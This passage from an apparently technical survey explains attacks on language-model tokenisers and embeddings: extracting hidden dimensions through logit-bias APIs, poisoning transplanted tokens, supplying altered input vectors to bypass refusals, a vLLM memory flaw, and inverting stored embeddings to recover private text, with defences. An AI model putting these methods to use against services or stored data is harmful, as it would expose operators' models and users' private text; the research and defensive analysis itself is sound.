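| Vocabulary | AUC, 2025 attack | AUC, 2026 attack | Sites detected at 1% false alarms, 2025 | Sites detected at 1% false alarms, 2026 |
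|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

Larger vocabularies leak more because they have room for rarer strings. The last two columns matter most to anyone accusing a developer of training on a particular site. Half of the sites in the benchmark were in the training data, and about 97% of the sites flagged at the 1% false-positive setting had been used. If a developer had used only one site in a hundred, about 27% of the flagged sites would have been in the training data. A flag could then justify asking the developer for records, but would be weak evidence by itself.

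#### Defences and their cost

A developer can remove rare tokens, randomise the merges or limit how much any one site contributes. Jain, Upman and Gowda tested each defence on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The main drawback is weaker compression, because each token covers fewer bytes and the same text needs more tokens.

| Defence | AUC, original attack | AUC, adapted attack | Cost |
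|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens most typical of the training sites | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.27% fewer bytes per token |
| Delete tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.609 | 0.761 | 0.5% to 1.1% fewer bytes per token, according to Tong and colleagues |
| Delete tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences | not given | 0.591 | about 115,000 tokens lost |
| Randomise the merges | not given | 0.710 to 0.712 | not measured at this setting |
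| Limit each site's contribution | not given | 0.725 | 1.2% fewer bytes per token, measured on a 12,000-token vocabulary |

Deleting a site's typical tokens is itself detectable, because the site's text then splits into more tokens than similar text from elsewhere. Only the most drastic deletion, which removed more than half of the vocabulary, brought detection close to chance. Limiting each site's contribution resembles what Land and Bartolo recommend against glitch tokens. It lowered the AUC to 0.523 on the 12,000-token vocabulary, but a vocabulary that small has few rare tokens to begin with.

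The figures for undefended tokenisers may understate the risk. On the 80,000-token vocabulary, the defence of deleting tokens with fewer than 32 occurrences appeared to help the attacker, raising the AUC from 0.750 to 0.823. This is probably because the researchers retuned the attack for the defended tokeniser, and similar tuning would probably have improved the attack on the undefended one.

### What the weights add

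A model's weights can help show whether a string in its vocabulary also appeared in its own training data. In September 2025, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models provided such evidence about GPT-5, whose weights are secret. The vocabularies are almost the same, so an independent analyst could use the gpt-oss embedding table to choose which tokens to test on GPT-5.

The analyst measured the length (norm) of each token's vector. One group of very short vectors probably belonged to unused tokens. The longest vectors, at about 245, belonged to common English words such as " accordingly" and " code". Among tokens with characters outside basic English, many of those with the longest vectors (about 195 to 214) were Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites. This was unexpected because unused tokens should have short vectors.

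GPT-5 was then asked to translate each of the Chinese tokens with the longest vectors four times. Of the 49 tokens in the published list, it translated 18 correctly every time and failed every time on 19. Since a model has no direct access to the characters inside a token, a consistently correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. Claude 4, which has a different tokeniser, translated all 49.

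The test cannot show which sources in GPT-5's training data contained the phrases. Those it recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, where they appear in both spam pages and moderators' blocklists, but they may be more common everywhere. The 19 failures show that a long vector does not reliably indicate that a model will recognise a token. Still, the 18 successes are evidence against 爱范儿's suggestion that OpenAI removed the spam from the model's training data and left it only in the tokeniser's.

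#### Clusters in the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for unwanted vocabulary in the output embedding matrix, without running the model. The method is singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix W as a product of three:

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in the model's internal space, and its singular value, stored in S, measures how strongly that direction affects the scores. The matching column of U shows which tokens' scores the direction raises or lowers. Miyashita listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions.

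In gpt-oss-120b, these lists included punctuation, software terms and Chinese characters. Gemma-2-2B's most tightly grouped list consisted of English words with the long s (ſ) of old printed books, which suggests that Google trained the model on many scanned historical texts. Several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's lists contained words that Miyashita considered too offensive to publish. They were present before and after instruction tuning, so they came from pretraining.

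This check doesn't take much compute, so a developer can easily run it before releasing a model, but a clean result means little. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a column of U and the matching column of V leaves W unchanged. Taking only the highest scores therefore misses the other end of each direction. Examining thirty directions also covers only about 1% of the 2,880 in gpt-oss.

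A list of offensive words also does not mean that the model will produce them. Instruction tuning changed Gemma's behaviour but hardly changed its output matrix, so other layers can determine which directions the model uses.

### Identifying a model by its token counts

Companies sometimes release a model anonymously to see how people rate it. Services that charge by the token still report how many tokens each request used, and different tokenisers give different counts. A tester can send many short texts, subtract the fixed number of tokens that the chat template adds to each, and compare the results with the counts from known tokenisers.

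The token count of one text is rarely enough to identify a tokeniser. OpenAI's two vocabularies split "tiktoken" in different places, but both produce three tokens. If a wrong tokeniser had an independent 80% chance of matching each count, it would match 95 in a row less than once in a billion attempts. For a similar tokeniser with a 95% chance of matching each count, the probability would be about 0.8%, so a good test uses texts for which similar tokenisers produce different counts.

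OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, launched an anonymous model called Pony Alpha on 6 February 2026. Two days later, *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) described a script for comparing the model's token counts with those of known tokenisers. The post warns that this comparison can identify a family of tokenisers but not a specific model, so it could not distinguish GLM-5 from a hypothetical GLM-4.8. Pony Alpha was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the Hugging Face article *GLM-5* recounts.

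The same thing happened in August with Ox Alpha, another anonymous model on OpenRouter. A tester reportedly found that its token counts matched those from GLM-5's tokeniser on all 95 texts tested. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources 'Ox Alpha' model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), users soon suspected that the model was Z.ai's, and the company confirmed this by releasing it on 26 August. The test had pointed to the right company, but the model was a new one rather than GLM-5 itself.

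A tester can distinguish models that share a tokeniser only by comparing their behaviour, such as how often each picks a given number when asked for a random one. A service could defeat the token-counting test by reporting only rounded totals, but this would make it harder for customers to check their bills.

### Why the scores reveal the hidden dimension

At each step, a model computes a score (logit) for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, all from a single internal vector of only d numbers, where d is the hidden dimension. This limits how the scores can vary, so anyone who sees enough of them can work out d.

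The two-dimensional example from the first section had output vectors (2, 1) for " great", (1, 1) for " fine" and (−1, 0) for "!". Three different prompts might give these results:

| Internal vector (secret) | Scores for " great", " fine", "!" |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (4, 3, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (7, 4, −3) |

The third row of scores is 3 times the first minus 5 times the second. An outsider can check this from the scores alone, and further prompts would only produce more combinations of the same two rows. The rank is the smallest number of rows that can be combined to produce all the others. Here it is 2, which is the hidden dimension.

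In general, let W be the output matrix, with V rows and d columns, and let H hold the internal vectors from n prompts as its columns. The table of all the scores is

Q = W H

The rank of Q is at most d, because a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors and W has only d columns. With more than d varied prompts, the rank normally equals d. For a model the size of gpt-oss, the outsider would need only slightly more than 2,880 prompts and the scores of slightly more than 2,880 of the 201,088 tokens.

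Rounding errors complicate this, because they make every row slightly independent of the others. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore computed the singular values of Q and looked for the point where they suddenly drop. This gave 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2,048. The one larger error, 757 instead of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, arose because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

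#### The 2024 extraction

Commercial services returned only some of the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to discourage a word. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring other tokens into the top five, a few at a time, then subtracted it from the returned log-probabilities. They removed the constant that softmax introduces by comparing each token's log-probability with that of a fixed reference token.

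With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of its models and found the correct hidden dimension of each. It was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, and each test cost one or two dollars. OpenAI asked them not to publish the figures for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently published an estimate of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

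Carlini and colleagues also recovered the output matrix W of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix G. They could not determine G because multiplying W by G and the hidden states H by G⁻¹ leaves the scores unchanged. The recovered matrix is one layer and can't generate text without the rest of the model. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for it, although the hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size.

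OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't say exactly how, but it recommends several measures:

- replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which prevents the attack but also some legitimate uses
- refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive
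- adding noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to customers

Hiding the log-probabilities does not protect the scores while users can still set a token's bias. An attacker can raise the bias until the model picks that token, and so measure its score indirectly. The best version of this method needed 3.7 requests per score, compared with one request for every four scores when log-probabilities were available. The problem persists. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes a way to recover the scores from the arithmetic of an exposed bias option.

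#### Other uses of the same algebra

Anyone who knows the output matrix can also calculate the internal vector from the scores. In the example, " fine" scores 1 less than " great" and "!" scores 5 less. If the internal vector is (x, y), the differences between the output vectors give −x = −1 and −3x − y = −5, so the vector is (1, 2). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that even someone who does not know the matrix can recover the internal vector from log-probabilities, up to an unknown linear transformation. The paper uses this result to compress the input to a system that reconstructs hidden prompts. A service that publishes full probabilities may therefore expose its customers' text as well as its own design.

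The geometry can also help verify which model produced an output. Most models rescale the final internal vector to a nearly fixed length, which puts it on a sphere. Multiplying a sphere by a matrix turns it into an ellipsoid, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses this ellipsoid to identify the model behind a set of log-probabilities. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, or about 4.2 million for a model the size of gpt-oss. A forger would need roughly that many outputs to reconstruct it, compared with about 2,880 to find the hidden dimension.

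### Token lengths in encrypted traffic

Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker learns only what the service returns. Someone who can observe a customer's network traffic, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi network, may also learn the lengths of the tokens in an answer. Chat services usually stream their answers as the model produces them. Encryption hides the content of each packet but not its size, so if each packet carries one token, the observer can work out that token's length.

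Suppose a service streams "tiktoken is great!" with 200 bytes of fixed overhead per packet:

| Token | Length in bytes | Packet size | Packet size with padding to 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 201 | 216 |
| ikt | 3 | 203 | 216 |
| oken | 4 | 204 | 216 |
| (space)is | 3 | 203 | 216 |
| (space)great | 6 | 206 | 216 |
| ! | 1 | 201 | 216 |

The observer subtracts the overhead and gets lengths of 1, 3, 4, 3, 6 and 1. Many sentences fit these lengths, but a model trained on typical chatbot answers can rank them by likelihood, and it will do best on stock phrases. Recognising a topic is easier than recovering the text, because a classifier needs only a general resemblance to other answers on the same subject.

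Padding adds meaningless bytes to each packet. In the table, it makes all six packets the same size and increases the traffic by only about 6%, since most of each packet is overhead. A very long token would still stand out. For example, the gambling phrase 天天中彩票APP has 18 bytes, so as a single token it would be padded to 32 bytes.

Random padding hides the length of each token less completely. With 0 to 15 extra bytes per packet, an observer could still estimate the average token length in a 600-token answer to within about 0.2 bytes. A service can also put several tokens in each packet, which reveals only their combined length but makes the text appear in bursts.

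Padding does not hide the number of packets or the time between them, which may be enough to distinguish some topics. A service can hide the timing by sending packets at a fixed rate. Sending the whole answer at once in a padded block hides most of the remaining pattern, but users cannot start reading until the answer is complete.

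## Changed input vectors: embeddings altered at run time or in the model files

An attacker who sends text or token numbers can use only the vectors already in the model's embedding table, but one who supplies vectors directly or alters the table is not limited to those vectors.

### The points between tokens

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different prompts of n tokens. For six tokens from the gpt-oss vocabulary, that is about 6.6 × 10³¹ prompts. Each token's embedding has 2,880 dimensions, so each six-token prompt is one point in a space of 17,280 dimensions. Typed text cannot reach the points between these prompts.

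Suppose a model has two-dimensional embeddings, with "tea" at (1, 0) and "coffee" at (0, 1). The vector (0.8, 0.1) is 0.22 away from "tea" and 1.20 away from "coffee", so a program that converts vectors to text by finding the nearest token will print "tea". The model still calculates with (0.8, 0.1) and may answer differently than it would with the original vector for "tea".

Continuous changes to the vectors are therefore stronger than changes to the wording. Every prompt is also a sequence of vectors, so the worst answer that vectors can produce is at least as bad as the worst that text of the same length can produce. Bad answers are also easier to find by changing vectors. A writer has to swap whole words and see what happens, whereas anyone with the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each number in the vectors would affect the answer.

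Developers can alter input vectors as a quick test of a model's robustness. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, compared this test with a simulated attacker that combined six text-based methods and tried 727 prompts per harmful request. On 33 open models, the full attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request and the vector test took about 5. The vector test predicted the models' ranking well, but with 50 or more requests, asking the harmful questions directly predicted it better (a rank correlation of 0.94). With fewer requests, the vector test was more useful because robust models refuse almost every plain request, which makes them hard to tell apart.

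### Test-Time Safety Alignment

Small changes to the vectors can also make answers safer. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the vectors of each prompt while the model is in use:

1. The model answers the original prompt. OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, and the highest score counts.
2. If the score is below 0.1, the program leaves the vectors alone.
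3. Otherwise, it estimates from small random variations of the vectors which direction makes the answer less harmful, and moves them a short step that way.
4. It repeats this up to ten times, keeping the vectors close in direction to the originals.

The adjusted vectors decoded to the original tokens in every case, so a log of the prompt would look unchanged. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the moderation service flagged. The disguised requests hide a harmful aim in a role-play or similar framing.

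| Model | 2,000 disguised requests, before | After | 400 direct requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (4B) | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

Three other run-time defences left between 85 and 199 of Llama's 218 flagged cases. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma did worse because its vectors are shorter or its safety training is weaker.

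The zeros are limited evidence because the program uses the same moderation service to adjust the vectors and to count the failures. It stops once an answer passes the service's check, so the results mainly show that the program can nearly always get an answer to pass. A different judge might still flag some of the answers. The test also covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer.

Adjusting a disguised request took 12 to 28 seconds on average. The paper attributes the delay to the moderation service, but in its own timings the service took only 10% to 35% of that time, and running the model took the rest. A company that already has the moderation score could block a flagged answer at once. Adjusting the vectors may give the user a harmless answer instead of a refusal, but the main results measure only how harmful the answers are, not how useful.

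Altered embeddings can also make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embedding Poisoning* that security scans on model-sharing platforms often miss such changes. Saglam and Kalogerias did not get meaningfully harmful answers when they reversed their own method. They take this as indirect evidence that safety training protects the area around a prompt, but the result may only reflect the limits of small random variations.

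### Who can supply vectors

As with unusual splits, people who run an open model gain little from altering its embeddings, because they can fine-tune the model instead. Access to the embeddings matters more when it lets someone affect a model that another person runs.

Some servers accept vectors from their clients. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* gives the main legitimate reason, which is that another system, such as an image encoder, may already have produced them. In vLLM, the operator must switch the feature on. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* advises doing so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server.

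In vLLM's completions interface, the server applies no chat template to these vectors, so the caller supplies the whole conversation, including the system prompt and role markers. A defence such as nameless tokenisation therefore has no effect. In the chat interface, the server adds the template itself, but a caller could still put a special token's reserved vector inside a message.

NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* presents sending embeddings instead of text as a secure way to keep confidential data from the server. This protection is weak for ordinary text. Each unaltered vector is a copy of a row in the embedding table, so a server with the same table can look up the token.

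### The vLLM flaw and its repairs

In November 2025, a serious flaw came to light in how vLLM handles input vectors, unrelated to the vectors' meaning. A client can send an array in a "sparse" format, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions, and the server expands it into a full array. If the client declares six rows but gives a position in row 900, a program that doesn't check positions writes the value outside the memory it has set aside.

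PyTorch, the library that vLLM uses for such arrays, leaves this check off by default. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a malicious array could crash the server and might allow an attacker to run code on it. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. Red Hat rates it important in *CVE-2025-62164*, partly because an attacker could reach it over the network without logging in.

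GCVE's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* explains that the first fix, in version 0.11.1, only disabled the feature by default. A server could still crash if its operator enabled it. NVD (2026) lists versions from 0.10.2 until 0.13.0 as lacking the check.

The check depended on a setting shared by the whole server process, so simultaneous requests could interfere with it and let an invalid array through. Version 0.26.0 fixed this in August 2026. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the problem as medium severity in *CVE-2026-73557* (2026), and MITRE (2026) records no known exploitation.

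GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) describes a crash on certain models when a request contained only prompt embeddings. A sparse array of a few hundred bytes can also expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now limits the expanded size to 2 GiB by default. An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to exploit these flaws, so they are a more immediate danger to most operators than carefully chosen vectors.

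### A token that activates after transplantation

Someone who publishes a model can affect people who never run it but copy part of its vocabulary into another model. Developers do this when they combine models with different tokenisers. In tokeniser transplantation, a program takes tokens that only one model (the donor) has and creates vectors for them in another (the recipient). It can't copy the donor's vectors directly because the two models arrange their embeddings differently.

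A common method uses the tokens that both models share. Suppose the donor has "hot" at (1, 0), "drink" at (0, 1) and a token "cocoa" at (0.5, 0.8). The program describes "cocoa" as 0.5 × "hot" + 0.8 × "drink". In the recipient, "hot" is at (2, 1) and "drink" at (0, 2), so the same weights give

0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1, 2.1)

The recipient now has a vector for "cocoa" without any training. This works if the shared tokens relate to one another in similar ways in both models. If they don't, the same weights can produce an unremarkable vector in the donor but a very prominent one in the recipient.

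In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They added a token to a donor, which almost never produced it, but the recipient produced it frequently after transplantation. The attacker changed only the donor's vocabulary and the new token's vectors. Designing the token required reading the recipient's published weights and knowing the transplanting method, but not altering either.

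The result held for 65 pairs of models. One donor, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 recipients from five model families, although each recipient needed its own token. The attacker can choose the text that appears, which could make a service unusable or embarrass its owner. The attacker has much less control than with a hidden instruction, and the attack works only if someone transplants the token.

Testing the donor would reveal little because the token is inactive there, so it is more useful to test the recipient after transplantation and before release. Merging the recipient with a clean model left the new vector unchanged, and the statistical filters that Liu and colleagues tried did not detect it. Light fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts similar to the training data.

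Such a test needs many varied prompts. If a token appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 100 answers won't contain it 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 won't contain it less than 1% of the time. A developer can also leave out any new token that the product doesn't need.

### Training on altered vectors

Continuous adversarial training tries to make the model itself resistant. For each harmful request x in the training data, the program finds a small change δ to the vectors that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. It then adjusts the model to minimise

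−α · log [p(refusal | x + δ) / p(harmful answer | x + δ)] − log p(good answer | harmless question)

The first term rewards refusing despite the change, the second preserves ordinary answers, and α sets the balance between them. Each token's vector can move by a distance of at most ε. Searching for adversarial wordings during training would serve a similar purpose, but it takes far longer.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) trained six models this way, each in under 17 minutes. The table shows the average success rate of six text-based attacks, calculated from their results, and how often a judge preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

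| Model | Attack success before | After | Answers preferred before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The training works against these attacks, but Mistral's answers became so much worse that few people would want to use it. Fu and Wang propose a variant that also evens out the singular values of the embedding table. The variant raised Mistral's share of preferred answers to 29.1% and Vicuna's to 65.1%, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 29.7%.

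It isn't obvious why training on altered vectors should protect a model against harmful text. Every possible prompt can be represented as vectors, but the small radius around one request may contain no other tokens. Fu and Wang studied this in a much simpler model, a one-layer network that solves regression problems from examples in its input. They proved that the upper limit on the model's error when someone alters those examples falls as the training radius ε grows. This supports the idea that protection carries over from vectors to inputs, but regression is a very different task from refusing harmful requests.

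#### Later tests

Protection against inputs close to known harmful requests may not extend to the same requests in quite different words. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested this with a language model that wrote varied, natural-sounding prompts. Continuous adversarial training had cut the success rate of an older automated attack on Llama 3 8B from 39% to 4%, but the new prompts succeeded for 88% of the harmful requests.

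Their own method adds such prompts to the training data and then alters the vectors as before. In the table, a request counts as a failure if any of five attacks succeeded. Helpfulness is the score on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, failures | Helpfulness | Qwen2.5 14B, failures | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 74.8% |
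| Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 46.4% | 93% | 54.4% |
| With varied prompts added | 36% | 46.4% | 18% | 46.4% |

The improvement is large, but the test favours the new method because the same technique was used to generate both its training prompts and the hardest test prompts. With varied prompts but no altered vectors, another attack still succeeded 88% of the time on Llama.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed for either model, so a developer who checked only them would miss the loss of helpfulness. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found the same danger with WARDEN, which weights each training example in proportion to exp(loss / t), so the examples the model handles worst get the most weight. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when t is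 1 and 55% when t is 10.

One version of WARDEN cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 6.25% to zero, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless questions, down from 100%. With another version, the model still answered all the harmless questions, and 4.5% of attacks succeeded. Each test used only 40 questions or requests, so small differences mean little.

### Checking files and refusing vectors

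Training does not protect a copy of the model that somebody alters afterwards. A user can detect such a change by comparing the file's checksum, a short value calculated from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. Any accidental change to the file, and practically any deliberate one, gives a different value. A digital signature also confirms who issued the file, which helps if an attacker could replace the checksum along with the model.

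These checks have to cover the tokeniser, the chat template and any program code as well as the weights, because code that runs after the lookup can alter vectors while the embedding table stays intact. They also can't detect a harmful file that its own publisher signed, such as a donor model with a planted token.

If a checksum differs for a legitimate reason, such as fine-tuning, a user can compare the embedding tables row by row. Many forms of light fine-tuning don't change the table, so a few changed rows would be suspicious. Full fine-tuning changes many rows slightly, which makes a small malicious change harder to find. A transplanted token has no earlier row in the recipient model to compare with, so the user still needs to test its behaviour.

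For a public service, the most reliable protection is to refuse vectors from users, and customers who send only text lose nothing. A service that needs images can accept the image files and run the encoder itself. If it must accept vectors for text, it can replace each with the nearest row in its embedding table. The vectors that *Test-Time Safety Alignment* changes still decode to the original tokens, so this would remove its changes, along with any harmful changes of the same kind. The service would then have to treat the result as untrusted token numbers and re-encode it. The method would also ruin image vectors, which don't correspond to tokens.

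## Embedding inversion: recovering private text from stored vectors

An attacker who has copied a database of text embeddings can try to reconstruct the private texts behind them, which is called embedding inversion.

### Why stored vectors seemed safe

A search system embeds each document once and keeps the vector, so a new question needs only one new embedding. Many organisations keep these vectors in a database rented from a specialist host such as Pinecone or Weaviate. Usually, the document owner sends the host only vectors. The host finds the stored vector nearest to the question's vector and returns its ID number, and the owner looks up the matching text on its own system.

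An embedding of 1,536 numbers means nothing to a human reader. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that operators commonly assume embeddings keep a text's meaning but discard its wording. An organisation trying to minimise the personal data it holds might therefore delete the texts and keep the vectors, but it still holds the data if someone can turn the vectors back into text.

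A vector has more than enough room for a short text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, specifying one token takes about 16 bits, and specifying 32 takes about 500. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits. Embedding models aren't trained to store the wording, but two different short texts almost never get exactly the same vector, so in principle each vector identifies its text.

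### Guess, embed, compare, correct

An attacker can't find that text by trying every possibility, because 32 tokens allow about 10¹⁵⁰ combinations. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a practical method called vec2text:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors makes a first guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector.
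3. A second model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the guess stops getting closer.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions, in which the stolen vector is (0.60, 0.80):

| Guess | Its vector | Cosine similarity to the stolen vector |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting is today | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| The meeting is on Monday | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |
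| The meeting is on Tuesday | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 |

A similarity of exactly 1 confirms the guess, so the attacker knows when the text is right without having seen the original.

Earlier methods had recovered many of the words in a text but rarely their order. Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, embedded with Google's open model GTR-base. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates in each round raised this to 92.0%.

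The researchers also tested the method on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which others had replaced the patients' names with invented ones. It recovered 89% of the full names but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. The recovery of names was especially worrying because names are rare words, which one might expect an embedding to represent imprecisely.

Even then, the attack required little computing power or money. Training the slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors. Making the training pairs meant embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each, which cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

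### The 2025 reproduction

*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main experiments because these results were so much better than earlier ones. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |
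| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, about 32 tokens | 60.9% | 4.8% |

The poor result in the last row reflects a different choice of model, not a failed replication. Morris and colleagues never released the inversion model they had trained for 32-token texts, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which did badly on shorter texts. The other two results matched the originals almost exactly, but the reproduction used the original trained models, so it did not test whether someone starting from scratch would get the same results.

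Seputis and colleagues also embedded passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. The inversion model for OpenAI's embeddings had been trained on web passages, but it still recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The inversion model for GTR-base recovered none. Even a 4% recovery rate would be useful to an attacker who could test the results on a login page.

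### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes trained new inversion models for GTR-base and two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each on 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. These are the shares recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and spaces at the ends:

| Category | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
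|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The general instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of program code | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The health-related texts are chatbot requests that contain a word such as "disease" or "doctor", not patient records. Many follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of…", and Elaasar and Lopes suspect that this repetition made them easier to guess. They did not run the attack without the vectors, so their results don't show how much of the text the vectors revealed and how much a language model would have guessed without them.

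The researchers also warn that their results don't rank the three embedding models by privacy in general, because another attack might produce a different order. The results don't show how often an attacker would recover a name, a number or a diagnosis, or that embedded code is safe. They also don't show that longer vectors leak more, since the models differ in much more than vector length. The researchers trained each inversion model only once, and retraining might change the figures. A different sample of 800 texts would probably move the 47.4% by no more than 3.5 percentage points either way, so the gap between health-related and general instructions is not due to sampling.

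Inexact reconstructions were usually close in meaning, but the details could change. For example, the attack on OpenAI's model turned the vector for a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults into a question about the symptoms of the disease and how to treat it. An attacker would learn what the person was worried about but could not rely on the reconstruction as evidence of what they wrote.

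These rates are far below the 92% reported in 2023, but they don't mean that embeddings have become safer, because both studies used the same embedding model, GTR-base. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one candidate per round. They also trained their inversion models on passages of up to 128 tokens, while the test texts probably had fewer than 20. A mismatch in length had weakened the attack in the 2025 reproduction.

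### How recovery depends on length

Elaasar and Lopes used a single range of lengths, which made their categories comparable but meant they could not measure the effect of length. The earlier work measured that effect. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original. The texts come from five public collections, and the embeddings from OpenAI's ada-002.

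| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M news and tweets | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Natural Questions passages | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| TREC news articles | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Seputis and colleagues suspect that the gaps between the last two columns come from unreleased, longer-trained models and from samples as small as 90 texts. In both studies, recovery falls steeply as texts get longer. A vector is the same size whether it represents ten words or a hundred, so a longer text leaves less room for each word.

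An inversion attack can recover private information even when its BLEU score is low. At 128 tokens, the original attack still recovered roughly half of the individual words. The risk of exact recovery is greatest for short entries, such as chat messages, search queries and form fields. A longer document is more likely to reveal its subject and some of its names than its exact text.

### What an attacker needs

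For vec2text, an attacker needs the stolen vectors, access to the embedding model that produced them, and many pairs of texts and vectors for training. If the embedding model is public, the last two are easy to get, because anyone can embed public text and make the pairs. Later methods need less:

| Method | Access to the original embedding model | Pairs of texts and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text (2023) | yes | millions |
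| ALGEN (2025) | yes | a few |
| Zero2Text (2026) | yes | none in advance |
| vec2vec (2025) | no | none |

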